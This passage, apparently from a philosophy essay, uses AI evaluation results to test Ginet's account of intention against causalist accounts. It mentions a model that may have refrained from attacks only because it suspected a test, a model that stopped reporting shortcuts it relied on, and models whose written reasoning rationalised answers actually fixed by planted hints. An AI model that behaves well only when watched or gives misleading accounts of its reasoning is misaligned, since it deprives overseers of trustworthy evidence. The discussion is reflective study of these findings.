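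Testers could make the scenarios more realistic and see whether the attacks return. If they did, the model had probably held back largely because it suspected a test. If they didn't, the wrongness of the attack would be enough by itself to stop the model, but it might still have been only a back-up reason in the earlier runs. This uncertainty matters less to a tester, who mainly wants to know what the model will do next, than to a philosopher who wants to know why it held back on a particular occasion. To explain that, a causalist would look for the process that stopped the attack on that occasion, while Ginet would look for what the model intended by stopping.

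### Looking for an intention that does nothing

Ginet and the causalists disagree about the case in which someone has the right intention about her action but the intention has no effect. None of these experiments produces that case. In choice blindness, the false reason comes after the action, so it never accompanied it. The shortcuts that Google's model stopped mentioning show that a cause can go unreported, which both sides accept.

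The hinted models come closest. Suppose a model writes several lines of chemistry in support of answer C, then answers C, and we find that a planted hint determined the answer regardless of the chemistry. Researchers would call the chemistry a rationalisation. Ginet could reply that the lines never expressed an intention, as he could about any written plan that turned out to have no effect.

To rule out this reply, an experimenter would need to establish whether the model has the intention without relying on what the model writes or on what the intention causes. The studies that change plans inside networks can't do this, because they identify a plan partly by its effects.
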